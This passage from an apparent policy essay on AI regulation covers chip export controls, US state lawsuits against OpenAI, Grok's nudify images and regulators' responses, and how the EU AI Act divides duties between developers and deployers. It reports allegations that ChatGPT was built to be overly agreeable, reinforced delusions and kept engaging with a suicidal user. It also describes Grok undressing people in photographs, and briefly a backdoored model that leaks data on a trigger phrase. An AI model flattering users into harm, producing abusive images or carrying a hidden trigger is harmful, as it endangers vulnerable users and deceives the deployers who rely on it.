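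Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own industry. Huawei's rising production and DeepSeek's plans fit this view, although China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. For now, Huawei can't meet demand at home and has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The criticism is stronger over the long run, because every Chinese developer that adapts its software to Huawei's chips reduces dependence on Nvidia's CUDA and makes the next American restriction less effective. The controls on memory and chip-making machines may delay this shift by years but probably won't prevent it.

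Chatham House also argues that shortages reward efficiency, and points to DeepSeek's cheap, competitive models. Better methods reduce the effect of the controls. If a new design gets 2.5 times as much out of each chip, as Moonshot says K3's does, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips can work as if it had a quarter. But the rival can read the paper and use the same design on ten times as many chips, so efficiency alone doesn't necessarily close the gap. Efficiency may also make safety worse, because methods that save memory and computing power make a published model cheaper for criminals to run.

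Chip controls may even encourage developers to publish weights. A shortage of chips was apparently one reason Moonshot published K3. The controls could therefore lead Chinese companies to build fewer strong models but publish a larger share of them.

Export controls are much better suited to slowing the development of new dangerous models than to containing those already released. They don't affect weights that are already public, and they don't apply to an American criminal who buys a graphics card within the United States. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

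### What else a duty on chips could require

As an alternative to blocking chip sales, a safety law could set up a register. Chip makers would record their buyers, buyers would report resales, and data centres would report any large cluster. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take more than nine months on 10,000 H100s, so a reporting threshold around that size would give a regulator time to ask who was training the model and how they planned to test it. The regulator would need to watch for unreported chips and for companies that split a cluster into smaller ones on paper.

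The US government could also attach conditions to export licences. For example, it could let a Chinese developer buy chips if the developer agreed to test its most capable models before publishing their weights and to share the results. A total ban on sales would rule out such a deal. The deal would be hard to enforce, though, because after delivery the government could do little except refuse the next order, and a developer with enough Huawei chips might not care. China could more easily place a similar condition on Huawei's customers, if it wanted to.

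A stricter duty would require chips to stop working unless their owners renewed a digital licence. This could make stolen or smuggled chips much less useful, but a fault or a stolen key could also shut down a hospital's computers. Foreign buyers could reasonably worry that Washington might switch off their data centres. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and a real shutdown function would help Huawei sell its own chips.

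Chatham House recommends combining limits on large-scale computing with checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud and what they can ask. The combination makes sense because a chip can't detect the purpose of its calculations. The same calculations can help a security team repair a program or help a criminal break into it, and a location check would give the same result for both.

A duty on chips would also have to exempt those below some size. If it covered every graphics card that could hold a 27-billion-parameter model, millions of people who only want to play games would have to register, and a criminal could still buy a used card for cash.

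## Applications: duties on companies that put models in front of users

A company that offers a chatbot to the public knows far more about how people use it than the maker of the chips it runs on. The company decided what the chatbot is for, wrote the advertisements and can usually read the conversations. It also has customers and money, which gives a court some power over it. In 2026 nine American states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, mostly under laws written long before chatbots existed.

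### Nine states against ChatGPT

Florida sued first, on 1 June. The attorney general's *Complaint* (2026) names several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, helped mass shooters, made teenagers dependent on it and collected children's data without their parents' consent. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, drew attention to Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025. Uthmeier says that ChatGPT kept engaging with Enneking although he often discussed suicide, and that OpenAI never alerted the authorities (The Capitolist, *Florida sues OpenAI*, 2026).

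Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which led people to trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Such cases can still become very expensive, as Meta had by then agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

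The eight states rely on their consumer protection laws. Florida does too, arguing for example that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it wasn't, but it also claims negligence, fraud, public nuisance and strict product liability. Under strict liability, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. It can win by showing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design created more risk than benefit. OpenAI may reply that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, but the parties settled before trial.

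Florida is suing to make OpenAI get verifiable parental consent before it collects data from children under 13, and stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. The state also wants damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. The complaint claims that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

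The other states want court orders that change how ChatGPT works, along with penalties and damages. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving models until OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows how far the complaints extend beyond children's safety. A consumer court is a poor place to decide on such limits, because it can compare an advertisement with a product but would struggle to judge the alignment of a model that no customer has used.

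OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. It said it would rather work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". An order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors, but the same consumer laws apply to them, and they would notice a large penalty.

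The states' hardest task will probably be proving causation. ChatGPT has so many users that some will harm themselves or others whatever it tells them. But OpenAI's records of the conversations may be much better evidence than courts usually have about what influenced somebody. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Many of the faults Florida alleges lie outside the model's weights, including the advertising, the weak age checks, the data collection and a memory feature that OpenAI switched on by default. A start-up that built a similar chatbot on a downloaded model could face the same claims, and it could fix all of these faults without changing the model. The chatbot's agreeable manner is harder to change, since a lot of it comes from training.

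### Grok and the nudify apps

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A campaign group estimated from a sample that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material (Vergnolle 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, while its safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of that year.

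X announced restrictions on image editing within weeks. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, welcomed them but kept its investigation open. Ofcom opened the investigation on 12 January and still hasn't reached a decision. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. During the investigation, it had also found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults, and X fixed the problem immediately.

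Ofcom can fine X £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw, or to make internet providers block the site. But in this case it can't investigate xAI, the company that built the image tool, because the Online Safety Act limits its power over the creation of images by standalone chatbots (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). Ofcom is therefore examining how X handled the risk of the images spreading.

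The European Commission is also still investigating. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X has to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports, and that in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has, and for X her evidence favours enforcement. But only very large platforms have to do these risk assessments, and most "nudify" apps, which exist to undress people in photographs, are tiny.

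Authorities have had some success against the small services too. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of them were offline or blocked in California. A company behind several popular services withdrew from Australia in November 2025 after the country's online safety regulator threatened to fine it. Both results are partly local, since a site that blocks Californians or Australians can still serve everyone else.

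The small services also depend on much bigger companies. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify sites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery and 54 used Google's sign-in system. Apple and Google removed a number of nudify apps from their stores in early 2026 after researchers listed them, but left X and Grok available even though three US senators had asked them to remove both. Payment companies had pushed Civitai to ban models of real people, but they kept processing X subscriptions in January, when X had limited some of Grok's image tools to paying users.

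It is hard to tell how much of the abuse moved elsewhere, though some clearly did, as when models banned by Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face. A year after San Francisco sued, the 85 sites together still had about 18.5 million visitors a month. Some abuse also continued on the same service. In June, months after xAI's promises, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

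### Europe's new ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has prohibited anyone from selling or supplying an AI system intended to make such images. The ban also covers general image tools if the company lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images without significant technical changes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

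The Commission enforces the ban against AI built into very large platforms, including Grok on X. National authorities are responsible for most small apps, and some aren't ready. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep the banned apps from spreading (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026).

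Many nudify apps run on open image models, and the ban is slightly less strict on the publishers of these models. When people get around a safeguard, the publisher must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation mentions open-source releases as an example. Much will depend on what regulators count as a significant technical change. Stable Diffusion, an early open image model, came with a filter that users could disable by changing a line or two of code. If regulators consider such a change insignificant, publishers will have to build the protection into the model, for instance by removing sexual images from the training data.

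### What Europe requires for high-risk uses

The AI Act permits most risky uses of AI but attaches duties to them. One of its two lists of high-risk systems covers uses such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams. The other covers products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, when AI performs a safety function in them.

The Act calls the company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name the "provider", and the organisation that uses it at work the "deployer". Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks CVs and a supermarket chain buys it. The software company is the provider, even if another company trained the model inside the tool. It has to assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of any training and test data, document the tool, make human oversight possible and show, before selling the tool, that it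 meets the Act's standards. The supermarket, as deployer, has to follow the software company's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI to help decide about them.

None of these duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed those for the first list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for the second from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU delayed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. That reason is fair, but people rejected by software for jobs or loans will wait another 16 months for this protection.

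They may wait longer, because a system on the market before the rules' start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore gain by launching its CV tool in November 2027. It would probably lose the exemption if it later replaced the underlying model, which most AI companies do fairly often.

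Simpler duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to make sure their chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine, and have had to label deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Does it matter that the model is open?

Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Airbnb has to tell European guests that they are talking to AI, and would have to do the same if the agent used Claude. If the agent promised a refund that Airbnb then refused to pay, the guest's claim wouldn't depend on who trained the model or where. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own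 actions, and didn't need to know what software the chatbot used.

If Airbnb also used Qwen to rank job applicants in Europe, that would be a high-risk use under the AI Act. Airbnb would be both provider and deployer, since it would have built the tool for itself. The Act exempts some open-source systems, but not high-risk ones, so Airbnb would have the same duties with Qwen as with a closed model.

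A company is more likely to be able to share the cost of a mistake with the developer if it uses a closed model. It has a contract with the developer and may be able to negotiate help or compensation. A model downloaded under the MIT licence comes "as is", with no warranty. If a company uses a DeepSeek model under this licence and the model causes an expensive mistake, the company will probably have to pay the full cost.

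### Repairing a model somebody else built

A deployer can fix many faults without changing the model's weights. If Airbnb's agent invented refund rules, Airbnb could put the real rules into its instructions, stop it from approving payments and send disputed cases to a person. If the agent made a mistake in one of every 200 refund conversations and a second check caught 90 per cent of those mistakes, a million conversations would leave 500 uncaught mistakes instead of 5,000. Airbnb could afford to compensate 500 guests, but a hospital couldn't accept the same error rate in doses of medicine.

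Other faults are easier to find than to fix. A company could test its CV-screening tool by submitting the same 2,000 applications twice, first with typical men's names and then with typical women's names. If the tool picked 600 applications the first time and 480 the second, the company would know it had a problem, but not what in the model's training caused it. It could remove the names, but the model might still infer an applicant's sex from a women's football club or a gap in employment.

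The company would then have more options with an open-weight model. It could train the model further on its own data and keep using the exact version it had tested, whereas the developer of a closed model may change or withdraw a version its customers rely on. But the company wouldn't get repairs automatically the way Fable 5's customers did. If Alibaba published a corrected Qwen, the company would have to notice the new version, test it and install it.

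A deployer is least able to protect against a hidden flaw in a model. Someone could train a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase and then leak data, and a deployer could run thousands of tests without trying that phrase. The deployer could still limit the damage by giving the model access only to the data it needs and by blocking connections to unknown addresses.

### Dividing the duties

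It seems sensible to give each duty to the organisation that can carry it out most cheaply. A model's developer knows the training data and can test for dangerous abilities once, so that thousands of customers don't have to. The company that builds the application knows whether it will advise children or summarise invoices. The employer or hospital that uses it can check whether staff review its decisions. If the law placed every duty on the developer, a developer like Alibaba would have to answer for uses it had never heard of. But developers would have little reason to look for faults their customers can't see if every duty fell on deployers.

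The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so it wouldn't apply to the publisher of a model like Qwen. The July amendments made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine.

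This could work well between OpenAI and a large customer, but it will be awkward for open models. Alibaba can't negotiate with everyone who builds on Qwen, since it doesn't know most of them. It could perhaps publish standard terms and good documentation with the weights. A cloud host could also sign an agreement, though it may know nothing about the training data. If neither happens, cautious companies may choose closed models for high-risk uses because a closed developer will at least sign a contract. The Act would then favour closed models somewhat, even though it gives the application company the same duties either way.

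A related rule applies when a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The company becomes the new provider, and the original provider has to hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. But the original provider can easily avoid these duties by stating clearly in its terms that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Europe's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and hold its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by defects, without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, unless the component is free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. In that case the injured person can still claim against the company that put the component in its product. Alibaba publishes Qwen partly to sell cloud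 computing, so a court may one day have to decide whether that counts as commercial activity.

### Harm with no business in between

Application duties do well under Kraakman's approach when the harm passes through a business like OpenAI. The table applies the four questions to the cases above and to someone who runs an open model on their own.

| Case | Who is within legal reach? | Can they see or stop the harm? | Can users go around the duty? | Main cost to lawful users |
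|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Both | Yes, with another chatbot | Age checks and less privacy |
| Grok on X | X and, under some laws, xAI | Both | Yes, with a nudify site | Refusals of some harmless edits |
| Small nudify site | Often only its suppliers | Both, but the harm is its business | Yes, with the next site | Very small |
| Private copy of an open model | Only the user, if the police find them | Nobody else can | There is no business to avoid | None from application rules |

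Users can go elsewhere in all three business cases, but this matters much less for ChatGPT. A lonely teenager who talks to it isn't looking for a harmful chatbot, so a safer default can protect that teenager even if worse chatbots exist. Someone who wants to digitally undress a classmate in a photograph is looking for what the law forbids and will often try another site. Making these images harder to create still helps, because Grok had put the tool in front of millions of people who might never have searched for one.

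These duties may harm lawful users most when they apply to ChatGPT. If OpenAI had to report every conversation about suicide to the authorities, some people would stop mentioning suicide to it, including those whom a calm answer and a helpline number might have helped.

Application rules don't cover a man who runs an open image model on his own gaming PC. Regulators have no provider to fine and no app to remove from a store, and the AI Act's duties on deployers exclude purely personal use. If he makes illegal images, the authorities can prosecute him under criminal law if he shares them or a victim learns of them. A ransomware group running its own copy of Kimi K3 is also outside application rules but subject to criminal law. Its victims never agreed to any terms of service and may not find out which model the group used.
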